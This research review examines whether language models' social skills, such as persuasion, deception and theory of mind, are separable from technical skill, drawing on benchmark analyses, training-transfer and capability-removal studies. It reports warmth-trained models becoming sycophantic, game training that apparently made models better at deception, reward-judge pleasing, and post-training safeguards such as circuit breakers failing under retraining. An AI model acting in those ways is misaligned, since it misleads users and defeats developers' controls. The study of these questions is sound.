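Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports a more recent sign of a further dimension. The first component explained about half of the variance in scores and had positive weights on all the main benchmarks. The second was only borderline significant. It had positive weights on agentic tasks, in which a model operates a computer or works through a long job, and negative weights on vision tests and the hardest tier of FrontierMath. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Claude,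 which gave it the name "Claudiness", and the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

Claudiness seems to reflect Anthropic's priorities, since the company is known for its focus on agentic coding. A social dimension might arise in the same way. If one company worked hard on conversation and neglected mathematics, its models' scores could produce a component that looked like social skill but only reflected that company's priorities.

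In the summer of 2026, an extension of Epoch AI's index from one axis to four produced axes for abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, agentic tasks and older question-answering tests. Only 6% of the possible scores were available. Without assumptions about which test-takers should outperform others, repeated runs settled on two different sets of axes. With data this sparse, the number and meaning of the dimensions depend partly on what the researchers assume.

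*CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) is the only one of these studies that includes social tests. It tested 54 open models on text versions of 13 psychological tasks. One task uses false-belief stories, and another has questions about what one person thinks another person thinks, nested up to seven levels deep. The remaining tasks cover memory, attention and confidence.

Two dimensions passed parallel analysis. The larger explained 39% of the variance, and scores on it rose with model size (r = 0.80). The other changed considerably when the researchers resampled the model families. It also doesn't look social, since it contrasts tasks such as spotting a repeated letter with tasks such as recalling a word list.

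Hou and colleagues also tested whether conventional task categories, including social reasoning, describe how models differ. They first predicted a model family's score on each task from its general level. Including its scores on other tasks in the same category reduced the prediction error by 3%, but the 95% interval ran from −6% to 6%. Of all possible ways to sort the tasks into groups of the same sizes, about 15% reduced the error at least as much.

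This is the most direct evidence so far against a separate social dimension, but it is weak. Only two of the tasks were social, and both test understanding of other people, not influence over them. Depending on how the researchers presented the false-belief stories, between 16 and 34 of the 54 models got every main question right, which makes the better models hard to tell apart. The prediction test also covered all five categories at once. In simulations where tasks clustered about as strongly as they do in people, the improvement in prediction was statistically significant only 26 times out of 100.

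### "Deep" and "contingent" general ability

A general factor shows that scores on different tests are correlated, but it doesn't explain why. Epoch AI describes two possible explanations. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs how well a model does on tasks that seem unrelated. Developers can raise only that ability, and raising it improves the model at everything. In a "contingent" world, abilities are independent and each takes separate work to improve, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want models that can do many things.

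Benchmark scores would be nearly the same whether or not a shared ability underlies them. Even if training in mathematics does nothing for coding, companies with bigger budgets can improve both, which would create a strong general factor without a shared ability. Removing the trend over time does not solve this, because companies also differ in how much they can spend in any given year.

The deep world matches the hypothesis that social and technical skill come from one ability. The contingent world matches the hypothesis that developers train them as separate skills side by side, and only in that world could a developer keep a model from becoming more persuasive just by not working on persuasion.

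Epoch AI considers Claudiness a small piece of evidence for the contingent view. Claude models became excellent at agentic coding without becoming exceptional at advanced mathematics, which suggests that gains in one area only partly carry over to others. Developers' heavy spending on specialised training data also suggests this, though they might spend the money even if gains carried over widely. Earlier AI systems include examples of both narrow and broad ability. AlphaGo was superhuman at Go and could do nothing else, while early language models outperformed many specialised systems after training only to predict text.

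Epoch AI suggests testing whether an unusual skill that developers have not trained for improves with general capability. Persuasion may be a poor candidate, because pre-training data contains a great deal of persuasive writing. The result would also depend on which persuasion test was used, as the comparison of persuasion tests on fifteen models showed.

### What the test sets leave out

None of the studies that found a dominant general factor could have found a social one, because their tests hardly touch on social skill.

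| Study | What the tests cover | Closest to a social test |
|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | Reasoning, mathematics, reading, knowledge | Exam questions on marketing |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | Science, mathematics, coding, long documents, following instructions | τ²-Bench, a test of conversational agents |
| Epoch AI, correlations | Mathematics, coding, reasoning, other | No social category |
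| Epoch AI, components | Science, mathematics, coding, vision, computer use | The Agent Company, a set of office tasks |
| Krakauer | Mathematics, coding, science, general knowledge | None |
| Burnell and colleagues | Comprehension, reasoning, text prediction | Judging whether film reviews are positive and whether comments are toxic |
| Hou and colleagues | Memory, attention, confidence, social reasoning | False-belief stories and nested beliefs |

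None of the listed tests measures persuasion, negotiation or deception. Questions about marketing test knowledge, which is very different from the ability to sell something. τ²-Bench comes closer, and it loads highly on the general factor (0.82), but it tests whether an agent can serve a user rather than change the user's mind.

The general factor in these studies therefore reflects technical skill, knowledge and reading, and it shows that those abilities are closely linked. Extending this conclusion to social skill assumes that social skill is linked to them too, which is the question at issue. The lack of social tests is not evidence for a separate social dimension either, since the general factor might be just as dominant if they were added.

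Studies that did include social tests were too small to show whether social skill is a separate dimension. No one has correlated Social Arena's ratings of 15 models with a technical index, and Xu and colleagues correlated social and mathematics scores across just 12 models. In the persuasion comparison, most of the agreement between tests disappeared after the researchers adjusted for capability, so there may be no broad social factor, only narrow skills. In that case, a developer might still be able to hold back one skill, such as fraud, without affecting the others.

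### The comparison with people

Psychologists measure emotional intelligence partly with ability tests. People answer questions about, for example, what someone is feeling, and some answers are better than others. Scores on these tests correlate moderately with general intelligence, so people who reason well are, on average, somewhat better at understanding emotions.

Scores on different tests are more strongly correlated in language models than in people. Ilić and Gignac report an average correlation of 0.73 between tests for the models, compared with a typical average of 0.45 to 0.50 for human cognitive tests. Some of the gap arises because the model tests had more questions, which reduces measurement error, and covered a narrower range of abilities. For the shorter tests alone, the models' average was 0.63.

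For individual pairs of tasks, the correlation can differ far more between models and people. Hou and colleagues compared digit span (repeating a list of numbers) with the Stroop task (naming a colour while ignoring a conflicting word). Scores on the two had a correlation of 0.44 among models and 0.06 among people. For two working-memory tasks, the correlation was lower among models (0.08) than among people (0.32).

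Abilities also vary for different reasons in people and in models. People have similar brains, and nearly all of them get years of practice with other people, however good they are at mathematics. Models differ in size, age, training data and their developers' commercial aims. A company can spend months training a model on problems with checkable answers and give it no new practice in conversation, which has no real equivalent in a human childhood. The human correlation also concerns understanding emotions, so even if models resembled people, it would be a poor guide to their skill at persuasion or deception.

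### A data set that could settle it

A suitable data set would have at least three tests for each of the four social skills, because one or two tests are not enough to identify a factor reliably. It would have about as many technical tests as social ones. Both groups should mix multiple-choice questions with longer interactive tasks. Otherwise, a factor that appeared to be social might only reflect the difference between the two formats.

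Researchers would also need to separate ability from willingness, either by testing models before their final safety training or by comparing them only on tasks that all of them attempted. Otherwise, models that refuse to manipulate people would do badly on persuasion, negotiation and deception, and those shared low scores would look like a social factor.

The number of models depends on how strong a social dimension the study should be able to detect. Suppose two social tests have a partial correlation of r after the researchers adjust for technical skill and release date. To have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, they need roughly

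n = (2.8 / z)² + 5, where z = ½ ln[(1 + r) / (1 − r)]

For r = 0.3 this gives 87 models, and for r = 0.2 it gives 196. With only 15 models, as in the persuasion comparison, r would have to be about 0.7. A hundred models would be a reasonable target. They should come from at least ten developers, so that one company's style isn't mistaken for a separate social dimension, and adaptations of the same base model should count as one model.

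Testing a hundred models in persuasion trials with people would be very expensive. The largest such trial so far used almost 77,000 participants for 19 models. A practical compromise would be to test all the models on simulated listeners and about ten of them on people, to check that the simulated results hold for people.

Krakauer controls for release date with a straight line, which is crude because progress sped up in 2024 and a line leaves some of that change in the data. Subtracting the average score of all models released in the same quarter would be better, and a hundred models over two years would give about a dozen per quarter. Adjusting for size as well tests only whether the skills go together among equally large models. If size raises one ability that underlies both skills, that adjustment removes part of the effect the researchers are looking for.

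Finally, the researchers would predict persuasion scores for models from a developer they had left out of the analysis. If technical scores predict persuasion about as well as coding scores predict mathematics, a single dimension is enough. If adding negotiation and deception scores clearly improves the prediction, there is a social dimension. If neither technical nor social scores predict persuasion well, even though the persuasion tests are reliable, persuasion is a separate skill.

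## Whether training one kind of skill improves the other

A training experiment can show why two skills go together, which even a strong correlation across a hundred models would not. A copy of a model trained on a single kind of task has the same size, pre-training and developer as the original, so none of these can explain a difference between the two models.

The experiment also needs a control, which is another copy of the model trained for just as long on neutral text. If the persuasion score rises from 30 to 33 after training on mathematics, but from 30 to 32 in the control, the mathematics accounts for only one of the three points. The other two come from something that nearly any further training teaches, such as answering in the expected form. Researchers also have to test both directions, because training on mathematics could improve persuasion without the reverse being true.

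### From mathematics to other skills

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained Qwen3-14B-Base on about 47,000 mathematics problems. They compared reinforcement learning on checkable answers with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learned to reproduce a larger model's worked solutions, with or without long reasoning. The table shows scores in percent.

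| Test | Before training | Reinforcement learning | Supervised, long reasoning | Supervised, no long reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (four tests) | 28 | 54 | 50 | 32 |
| Science, coding, planning and medicine (four tests) | 30 | 51 | 45 | 44 |
| Conversational questions about a text (CoQA) | 10.0 | 28.2 | 1.7 | 5.3 |
| Common sense about time (MC-TACO) | 67.7 | 74.0 | 38.2 | 66.1 |
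| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2 | 70.0 | 42.3 | 41.4 |
| Spotting invented facts (HaluEval) | 35.7 | 40.7 | 2.3 | 3.3 |

The averages in the second row are recalculated from the individual scores, because two of the published averages do not match them.

Reinforcement learning on mathematics raised every score in the table. Supervised fine-tuning raised the technical averages but lowered all four other scores. This is probably because reinforcement learning builds on the model's own attempts and so changes it less. When Huan and colleagues asked for a resignation email, the model trained by reinforcement learning produced 14 words or word pieces that the original would have ranked lower, while a supervised model produced 158, including many stray thinking words such as "Wait" and "Hmm".

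Huan and colleagues measured how far the gains spread by dividing the average proportional gain outside mathematics by the average proportional gain in mathematics. For reinforcement learning, this ratio was 29% on the four tests in the lower rows. Nearly nine-tenths of the gain on those tests came from CoQA, where the score almost tripled from a very low start. Without CoQA, the ratio is about 5%.

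The gain on CoQA may not reflect better conversation either. CoQA gives the model a text that contains the answers, so an initial score of 10% suggests that the model often failed to answer in the expected form. The supervised models' scores of 2% and 3% on HaluEval suggest the same problem. HaluEval asks for a yes or a no, so a model that guessed would score about 50%, and lost knowledge alone is unlikely to explain scores that low.

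None of these tests measures persuasion, negotiation, theory of mind or deception. The experiment shows that a developer can train a model on mathematics without damaging its other abilities, but it doesn't show whether the training makes the model better at influencing people. Huan and colleagues have published their trained models, so other researchers could run social tests on them and on the original model.

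The closest comparison is between DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, which share a pre-trained model. R1's extra reinforcement learning on checkable answers did not raise its average theory-of-mind score in tests by Gong and colleagues, though the limit on response length may have hidden a gain.

### Conversation in mathematics and code training

Researchers usually check technical training with technical tests. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026), for example, describes training Kimi K2.7 Code on 1,700 programming tasks. The model improved by 4.7 to 20.0 percentage points on all six outside benchmarks, but all six test coding.

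*Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (2026) reports that a small Qwen model's reasoning became more like a conversation as it trained on Countdown, a puzzle in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. The model more often asked and answered its own questions and set opposing views against each other, even though training rewarded correct answers and not style. Models first trained on examples written as conversations also improved at the puzzle faster than models first trained on monologues.

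This links a conversational form of reasoning to arithmetic, but the conversation involved no other person. A model can generate both sides of an argument without working out what anyone else believes or wants.

The other experiment, in *Learning to Learn from Language Feedback with Social Meta-Learning* (2026), did include a partner. A model practised mathematics problems over several turns with a teacher that had private information about the solution. The researchers then tested it on programming. It succeeded about as often as before on a single attempt, but did notably better over a conversation in which the teacher gave feedback. The model had become better at using corrections but not at programming by itself, which is a small dissociation between an interpersonal skill and a technical one. However, taking advice from a helpful teacher is much easier than changing the mind of someone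 who disagrees.

### Training on theory of mind

False-belief questions have definite answers, so researchers can train models on them with the same reinforcement learning they use for mathematics. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (*Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?*, 2025) trained five Qwen2.5 models on 3,200 questions about who believes what, then tested the models on the HiToM stories and on the school mathematics problems in GSM8K.

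| Model | HiToM, before and after | GSM8K, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | 30.3% → 70.8% | 48.0% → 45.5% |
| 1.5 billion | 40.7% → 79.2% | 70.3% → 67.5% |
| 3 billion | 39.2% → 81.2% | 86.7% → 86.2% |
| 7 billion | 52.2% → 83.3% | 92.0% → 91.6% |
| 7 billion, long-text version | 40.7% → 84.5% | 91.1% → 90.8% |

Theory-of-mind scores rose by 31 to 44 points, while mathematics scores fell slightly in all five models. The long-text model also beat GPT-4o's score of 69.0% on HiToM. If these scores measured a single ability, gains this large should have raised mathematics scores at least slightly.

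The smaller models, however, had mostly stopped reasoning about the stories. The 1.5-billion-parameter model's responses became 88% shorter as its accuracy nearly doubled. In one example, the smallest model copied the placeholder "reasoning process here" from its instructions and gave the same answer as a 7-billion-parameter model that had worked through the story. Lu and colleagues call this "reasoning collapse". Gong and colleagues describe it as a loss of performance compared with supervised fine-tuning. That is true of the smallest model, which scored 71% on HiToM against 81% with supervised fine-tuning, but even that model did far better than before training.

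The long-text model seems to have learned more than a shortcut. Lu and colleagues gave its reasoning on fourth-order questions to GPT-4o mini, whose accuracy rose from 30.5% to 91.8%. When they removed the final conclusion so that GPT-4o mini could not copy the answer, its accuracy was still 77.3%.

Supervised fine-tuning on the answers alone worked about as well on the theory-of-mind tests but drove GSM8K scores almost to zero. The models had probably learned to answer immediately, which ruins multi-step arithmetic. The way researchers train a social skill can therefore damage a technical one, even when the two skills do not conflict.

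In *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*, Sarangi and Salam (2025) tested whether these gains carry over to unfamiliar questions. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on every combination of three theory-of-mind data sets. Scores on the sets used in training rose sharply, in one case from 27% to 91.5%. On OpenToM, a set not used in training, the seven trained versions scored between 56.9% and 61.8%, about the same as the original model's 59.2%.

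After training on questions about first- to third-order beliefs, a model answered 73% of first-order questions correctly and 94% of fourth-order ones, although fourth-order questions are much harder to answer by following the story. The model had probably learned a pattern in how a script generated the questions. Lu and colleagues also found gains on other data sets, but scripts generated some of those sets too, using similar stories.

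The form of the reasoning may also matter. In *Learning Perception to Action Rules through Reinforcement Learning for Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2026), models first wrote short if-then rules. For example, if Noor believes the pitcher contains the oat milk, she will use it for the latte. Reinforcement learning with these rules raised average accuracy by 7.2% over free-form reasoning, and the models wrote less.

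These experiments show that training on a few thousand questions can raise a model's theory-of-mind score without raising its mathematics score. They are weaker evidence that theory of mind itself can improve alone, because much of the gain may come from getting better at a particular kind of question.

### From a murder-mystery game to mathematics

In *MARO*, Cai, Gu and colleagues (2026) found that social training made a language model better at mathematics. They had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct play murder mysteries in which each character has a private script, questions the others, searches for clues and votes on who the murderer is. The murderer wins unless the vote identifies them. After 100 games, the researchers trained the model, reinforcing the winners' words and actions and discouraging the losers'. They also balanced the two sides so that the model would not mainly learn the easier role.

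The table shows the results after training on the more complicated of two scripts, when the model reasoned step by step.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 37.4% | 42.6% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 55.4% | 59.4% |
| IFEval, lenient scoring | 69.4% | 72.0% |
| IFEval, strict scoring | 66.6% | 67.8% |

The controls were the untrained model, supervised fine-tuning on the winners' moves, and MAKTO, an earlier method that also learns from the outcome of the vote. All three did worse on both mathematics tests. Training on the complicated script helped more than training on a simple one. Scores on general knowledge tests improved only a little.

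The mathematics gain is modest and not very certain. On MATH-500, the model gave 26 more correct answers out of 500, a gain of 5.2 percentage points, with a standard error of about 3 points if the two runs are treated as independent. The starting score on GSM8K is also suspiciously low. Lu and colleagues measured 92% for the same model without the game training, and noted that its mathematics scores depend heavily on the prompt. If Cai and colleagues used a prompt that hid much of the model's ability, training on the game may have improved how well it follows instructions and presents answers rather than how well it calculates.

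It is also unclear how much social skill the game taught. An AI judge rated the trained model's interactions higher in most conditions, but the model's results in the game were mixed. The next table shows how often each side won when only one side was trained.

| Winning side | Simple script, no training | Simple script, this side trained | Complicated script, no training | Complicated script, this side trained |
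|---|---|---|---|---|
| Murderer | 59.3% | 58.9% | 41.9% | 53.1% |
| Other characters | 40.7% | 25.6% | 58.1% | 42.7% |

Training helped the murderer on the complicated script but made the other characters win less often on both scripts. Cai and colleagues attribute the other characters' losses to murderers who had become better at deception. That could explain losses in games where both sides were trained, but in the games shown here the trained characters faced an untrained murderer.

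A murder mystery also requires players to combine clues and eliminate suspects, so it resembles a logic puzzle more than most conversation does. To show that the social part of the game improved mathematics, the experiment would need to include models trained the same way on a solitary detective puzzle. Cai and colleagues repeated the training on Llama 3.1 8B but report only its social results, so the evidence for a gain in mathematics comes from one small model.

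### Training for warmth

Developers also train models to sound caring. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) rewrote the model's side of 1,617 real conversations in a warmer style while keeping the content. They then fine-tuned five models, ranging from Llama 8B to GPT-4o, on the rewritten conversations. On questions about medicine, general knowledge, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories, the warm models' error rate was on average 7.4 percentage points higher than the original models'.

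The gap widened to 11 points when the user stated a false belief, such as that London is the capital of France. It was largest, at nearly 12 points, when the user expressed sadness.

Unlike the murder-mystery study, this experiment controlled for the effects of further training. Ibrahim and colleagues fine-tuned two of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. These cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower, so warmth caused the losses, not further training in general.

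This is weak evidence of a trade-off between social and technical skill, because the warm models did about as well as the originals at school mathematics, and only the smallest model got worse on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of broad knowledge. Warmth is also a style, and a warm model isn't necessarily good at understanding or influencing people. The models probably kept most of their knowledge but became less willing to contradict people, especially unhappy ones.

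### Why checkable answers might pull technical skill ahead

Even if training in one kind of skill does little for the other, technical skill could still improve faster because practising it takes much less human time. Sarangi and Salam's training on a single data set used 900 questions, with eight attempts at each question in each of ten passes, for a total of 72,000 scored attempts. A program can check that many answers with almost no human effort. If every attempt needed a nine-minute conversation with a person, as in the British persuasion trials, the same training would take 10,800 hours of participants' time.

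Each of those conversations would also provide very little information. If individual opinions have a standard deviation of 25 points, it takes about 2,450 conversations with each of two versions of a model to have an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point difference in persuasive effect. Reinforcement learning averages over many attempts, so it doesn't have to settle every such comparison, but it needs more attempts when the reward is noisier.

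Another difficulty, which Yu, Qi and colleagues (2025) describe in *Sotopia-RL*, is that it is hard to tell from the final result of a conversation which remarks helped. In mathematics, a correct answer usually requires correct steps, so it is reasonable to reinforce all of them. But a negotiator can make a clumsy remark and still get a good deal, or build trust with small talk that has no visible effect until much later.

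Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026), in *Cognitive Dark Matter*, offer a similar explanation for why AI's abilities are so uneven. They argue that training lacks a signal for mental functions, such as social reasoning and emotional intelligence, that shape behaviour but are hard to infer from it alone.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. Their example is AI research, where systems have improved rapidly at tasks with a clear test of success, but expert reviewers rejected the papers that leading AI agents wrote. The example supports the argument from checkable answers only indirectly, because writing a research paper is open-ended but mostly technical.

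The example also shows that whether a task is checkable does not depend only on whether it is technical or social. False-belief questions have answer keys, games of deception have winners, and deals have values, which bargaining training has already used as rewards. Of the four social skills, the argument from cost applies best to persuading and deceiving people, because only a person can show whether the attempt worked.

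### Rewards from simulated partners and human ratings

Developers can avoid much of that cost by using a model in place of the person. Yu and colleagues did this in Sotopia, a simulated world in which two characters talk and each has a private goal. They first had GPT-4o play both characters, then had it look back over each finished conversation and judge how much every remark had contributed. The reward for a remark is

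reward = G × A

where G is how well the character achieved its goal and A, between 0 and 1, is the remark's share of the credit. With a result of 9 out of 10, a remark with A = 0.5 earns 4.5. GPT-4o also scored whether the remark helped the relationship and whether it drew out new information, and the final reward averaged all three scores after putting them on a common scale.

Yu and colleagues then trained a small reward model to predict these scores from the conversation so far, and used it to train Qwen2.5-7B. On Sotopia's hardest scenarios, the trained model scored 7.17 out of 10 for achieving its goals, compared with 6.97 for GPT-4o. Reinforcement learning improved on simple imitation only when GPT-4o had seen how the conversation ended before scoring each remark.

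The strongest objection to this approach is that a model may learn to please the judge instead of becoming more skilled. Yu and colleagues reject that explanation because the gains persisted with five different AI judges and five different partners, and human raters also preferred the trained model. But the human ratings rose much less than the ratings GPT-4o gave.

| Training method | Goal score from GPT-4o | Goal score from people |
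|---|---|---|
| Sotopia-π, an earlier method | 6.84 | 5.41 |
| Reward for achieving the goal only | 7.21 | 5.80 |
| Full reward | 7.81 | 5.89 |

From the earlier method to the full reward, the score given by GPT-4o rose by 0.97 and the score given by people rose by 0.48. The last step, adding rewards for relationships and information, accounts for 0.60 of the increase in GPT-4o's ratings but only 0.09 of the increase in people's. Most of the improvement people saw therefore came before that step.

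Developers can also train a reward model on human data, as in the British persuasion trials, and use it to score new drafts without recruiting anyone. Its predictions may become less reliable as the language model's outputs become less like the conversations the reward model learned from, so developers would still need to test on new people from time to time. That is far cheaper than having a person judge every attempt, so the cost of human feedback may slow progress in persuasion but is unlikely to prevent it if a developer wants a more persuasive model.

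## Experiments that remove or restrain a capability

Researchers can also test how closely social and technical skill are linked by lowering a model's social skill and measuring how much technical skill it loses. They then train the model further to see how easily the social skill returns. Social skill is separable if developers can lower it, or keep it low, with little loss of the model's other skills.

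Suppose an edit cuts a model's persuasive effect from 10 points to 3, while its mathematics score falls only from 80% to 79%. The skills look separable at this stage. If a few hours of further training then bring the effect back to 9 points, far less training than a model that had never learned to persuade would need, the edit only suppressed the skill, and anyone who can retrain the model can recover it.

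The two closest experiments both concern the understanding of other people, not influence over them, and both stop before the retraining.

### Altering a few parameters

Wu, Guo and colleagues (2025) looked for the parameters that theory of mind depends on in *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity*. They estimated how much a small change to each parameter would increase a model's errors on false-belief stories. They then selected the most sensitive parameters, excluding any that were also important for predicting ordinary web text, and set the selected parameters to the average value in the same part of the model.

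The experiments changed at most 0.0002% to 0.005% of the parameters, depending on the model. For Llama 3 8B, that was at most about 240,000 of 8 billion. The table gives average scores on eight types of theory-of-mind question for some of the 15 models.

| Model | Share of parameters altered (at most) | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.0030% | 61.7% | 49.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0.0016% | 64.9% | 47.9% |
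| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.0040% | 66.9% | 43.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 0.0026% | 38.3% | 38.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill Llama 8B | 0.0008% | 55.0% | 48.8% |
| Jamba 1.5 Mini | 0.0004% | 61.8% | 63.4% |

Leaving out Jamba, the average fell from 57% to 46%. Altering equally many parameters at random had virtually no effect.

The edit also made most models worse at repeating a text word for word and lowered most models' accuracy on MMLU, a test of broad knowledge. Within MMLU, scores on high-school mathematics and global facts fell less than average or rose, while scores on moral scenarios and logical fallacies fell more. This looks like a dissociation between social and technical skill.

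A more likely explanation is that the edit made the models worse at reading. Wu and colleagues traced the damage to rotary position encoding, the method most current models use to track word positions. Jamba does not use this method, and its score did not fall. Without word order, a model will have trouble working out who was in the room when the keys moved, but it may still be able to retrieve a fact or a formula.

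The scores for individual question types support this explanation. Six of the eight types are controls in which the character is not mistaken, for example because Linda phones James to tell him that she has moved his keys. Across the 14 models other than Jamba, scores fell by about a fifth on both the controls and the false-belief questions. An edit aimed at understanding other minds should have lowered scores on the false-belief questions more than on the controls.

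Zhang, one of the researchers, suggests in an account from the Stevens Institute of Technology that models use their patterns for tracking word positions to make social inferences. If so, damaging those patterns is a poor way to remove social skill, because the model needs them to follow any long text. The reported drop in theory-of-mind scores is also somewhat exaggerated, because Wu and colleagues tried up to 25 shares of parameters for each model and reported the one that lowered the scores most.

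### Neurons for social reasoning

*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) gives better evidence of separation. The researchers studied six open models with 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks in language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. The formal reasoning tasks involve arithmetic, logic and code, so they are close to technical skill. The social tasks cover emotions, beliefs, goals, relationships and norms.

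Each task consists of paired questions that differ slightly but have different answers. One question says that Ali has just won a competition and asks how he feels, and its partner says that he has just lost. For every neuron, a single unit inside the model, the researchers calculated

importance = (activity on the original question − activity on its partner) × sensitivity of the answer to that neuron

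A neuron gets a high score only if it responds to the difference between the questions and also affects the answer. Han and colleagues selected the top 0.1% of neurons for each task. Two tasks from the same domain shared 12.9% of these neurons on average, compared with 3.0% for tasks from different domains.

The researchers then tested whether the neurons affected accuracy. While a model worked on a second task, they set the neurons selected for the first task to the values those neurons would have had on the partner question. If both tasks relied on the same neurons, accuracy on the second task should fall.

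| Neurons altered | Loss of accuracy on other tasks in the same domain | Loss of accuracy in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

Altering the social neurons hurt social tasks about four times as much as other tasks, which is evidence for some separation between social and other abilities. Altering the formal-reasoning neurons hurt formal-reasoning tasks ten times as much as other tasks. Switching the neurons off instead gave similar results.

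But a loss of 7.9% leaves most of the social skill in place. The neurons that matter for one social task apparently matter only a little for others, so there may be no small group of neurons that a developer could remove to eliminate social skill in general. Reducing social skill further would involve more neurons and probably lower accuracy elsewhere by more. If the two losses grew in proportion, which they might not, halving accuracy on social tasks would lower accuracy elsewhere by about 13%. The 2.0% loss is an average over the three other domains, so the loss in mathematics and code alone could be larger or smaller.

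Results of this kind can depend heavily on how researchers measure the damage. In *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?*, Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria (2026) studied Command A+, a model with 218 billion parameters that sends each piece of text to a few of the 128 subnetworks, or experts, in every layer. They identified groups of 16 experts that seemed to specialise in mathematics, code, general reasoning, Arabic, Chinese or Spanish, then switched off one group at a time. A group passed their test if switching it off harmed performance in its own field more than switching off 16 random experts did, and at least three times as much as it harmed performance in any comparable field.

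Only the Arabic group passed reliably. The mathematics group looked separate when the researchers measured how well the model predicted correct solutions. When the model had to solve problems itself, switching that group off lowered its mathematics score by 16 percentage points and its general reasoning score by 11, though these tests had only 25 and 80 questions. Salomone and colleagues did not test a social group. The social neurons in Han and colleagues' study would pass Salomone and colleagues' rule on average, since 2.0 is about a quarter of 7.9, but the rule applies to the worst loss, which may be larger than the average.

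Removing theory of mind might also make a model worse at understanding its users. *On Emergent Social World Models* (Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues, 2026) reports evidence that theory of mind in language models is integrated with pragmatic reasoning, the ability to work out what a speaker means beyond the literal words. For example, someone who asks a coding assistant whether it can make a program faster wants it to make the program faster. A model that couldn't tell what people want would miss many such requests, however good it was at programming.

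Developers could instead build the separation in. In *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners*, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2026) divided the layers of a pre-trained model into four modules, for language, logic, social reasoning and knowledge of the world, and used post-training to specialise each one. Disabling a module caused substantial drops in performance. They report that the divided model matched or beat comparable ordinary models on school mathematics and a set of hard reasoning tasks, so separation by design need not reduce technical skill. However, all four modules started from a model that had already learned about people in pre-training, so anyone who deleted the social module would still have to check how much of that knowledge remained in the other three.

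### Keeping a subject out of pre-training

The best results on all three parts of the test come from other subjects, where developers left material out of pre-training instead of removing a skill afterwards. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) did this for biology that could help someone make a weapon. Its stricter filter discarded every document containing at least two terms from a list, which removed 8 to 9% of the collection. A milder version passed some of the flagged documents to a small model that judged whether they were really dangerous. Running the filters took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

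The researchers then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens of filtered or unfiltered text. The filtered models scored at chance on questions about dangerous biology when they had to judge each possible answer without seeing the others. They did about as well as the unfiltered model on general knowledge, common sense and reading.

The filtering also held up under retraining. After O'Brien and colleagues trained the filtered models on about 300 million tokens of the missing material, over 10,000 steps, the models still had much less knowledge of it than the unfiltered model. Safeguards that developers add after pre-training usually fail within a few hundred steps. One of the strongest, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's internal activity when a forbidden topic comes up. It quickly stopped working even when the researchers retrained the model on harmless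 Wikipedia articles.

Still, 300 million tokens is only about 0.06% of the text used to train these models, and the retraining took about 17 hours on two chips. The filtered models also answered well when the researchers gave them a passage containing the answer, so the filter was no defence against a model that could look things up.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual words and phrases instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to preserve biology, a closely related subject. A small classifier marked the medical tokens, and the researchers replaced each one with a blank that the model did not have to predict.

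To measure the effect, they asked how much computation an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally well:

slowdown = computation used to train the filtered model / computation an unfiltered model needs for the same result

For the largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, removing tokens caused a slowdown of more than 7,000-fold, compared with about 30-fold for removing documents. Both slowdowns grew with model size. The token-filtered model scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions. It lost a little accuracy in biology and none in other sciences or the humanities.

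Rathi and Radford also tested how hard it was to undo the filtering by retraining, compared with unlearning, in which a developer trains a finished model to lose a subject. Restoring medical knowledge took 13 times as much text in the token-filtered model as in the unlearned one. Document filtering was only 1.5 times as robust as unlearning. For medicine, then, a developer can keep one subject out with only a small loss in the most closely related subject, and make the missing knowledge considerably harder to restore.

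### Whether filtering would work for social skill

Dangerous virology appears in a small number of papers and manuals with a distinctive vocabulary, while knowledge of people is spread across novels, news reports, court judgments, forum arguments and product reviews. A filter that caught most of this knowledge would delete much of the text from which models learn language, and a filter that removed single words would delete most of a novel. Rathi and Radford's experiment slightly reduced the model's knowledge of biology because biology is closely related to medicine. Social skill is related to nearly everything people write about, so filtering it out would put more of the model's knowledge at risk.

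Models can also learn from very little text on a subject. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early language model, picked up some basic French from stray phrases in English documents. Any realistic filter that removes knowledge about people from training data would leave far more than that.

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering training data works for precise knowledge, such as scientific facts that appear in few documents, but not for general tendencies such as toxicity. In earlier experiments by other researchers, removing toxic or harmful text sometimes made models easier to manipulate into misbehaving. Social skill is an ability, so it does not fit neatly into either group. But like toxicity, it may be hard to filter out, because a model can learn it from almost any text about people.

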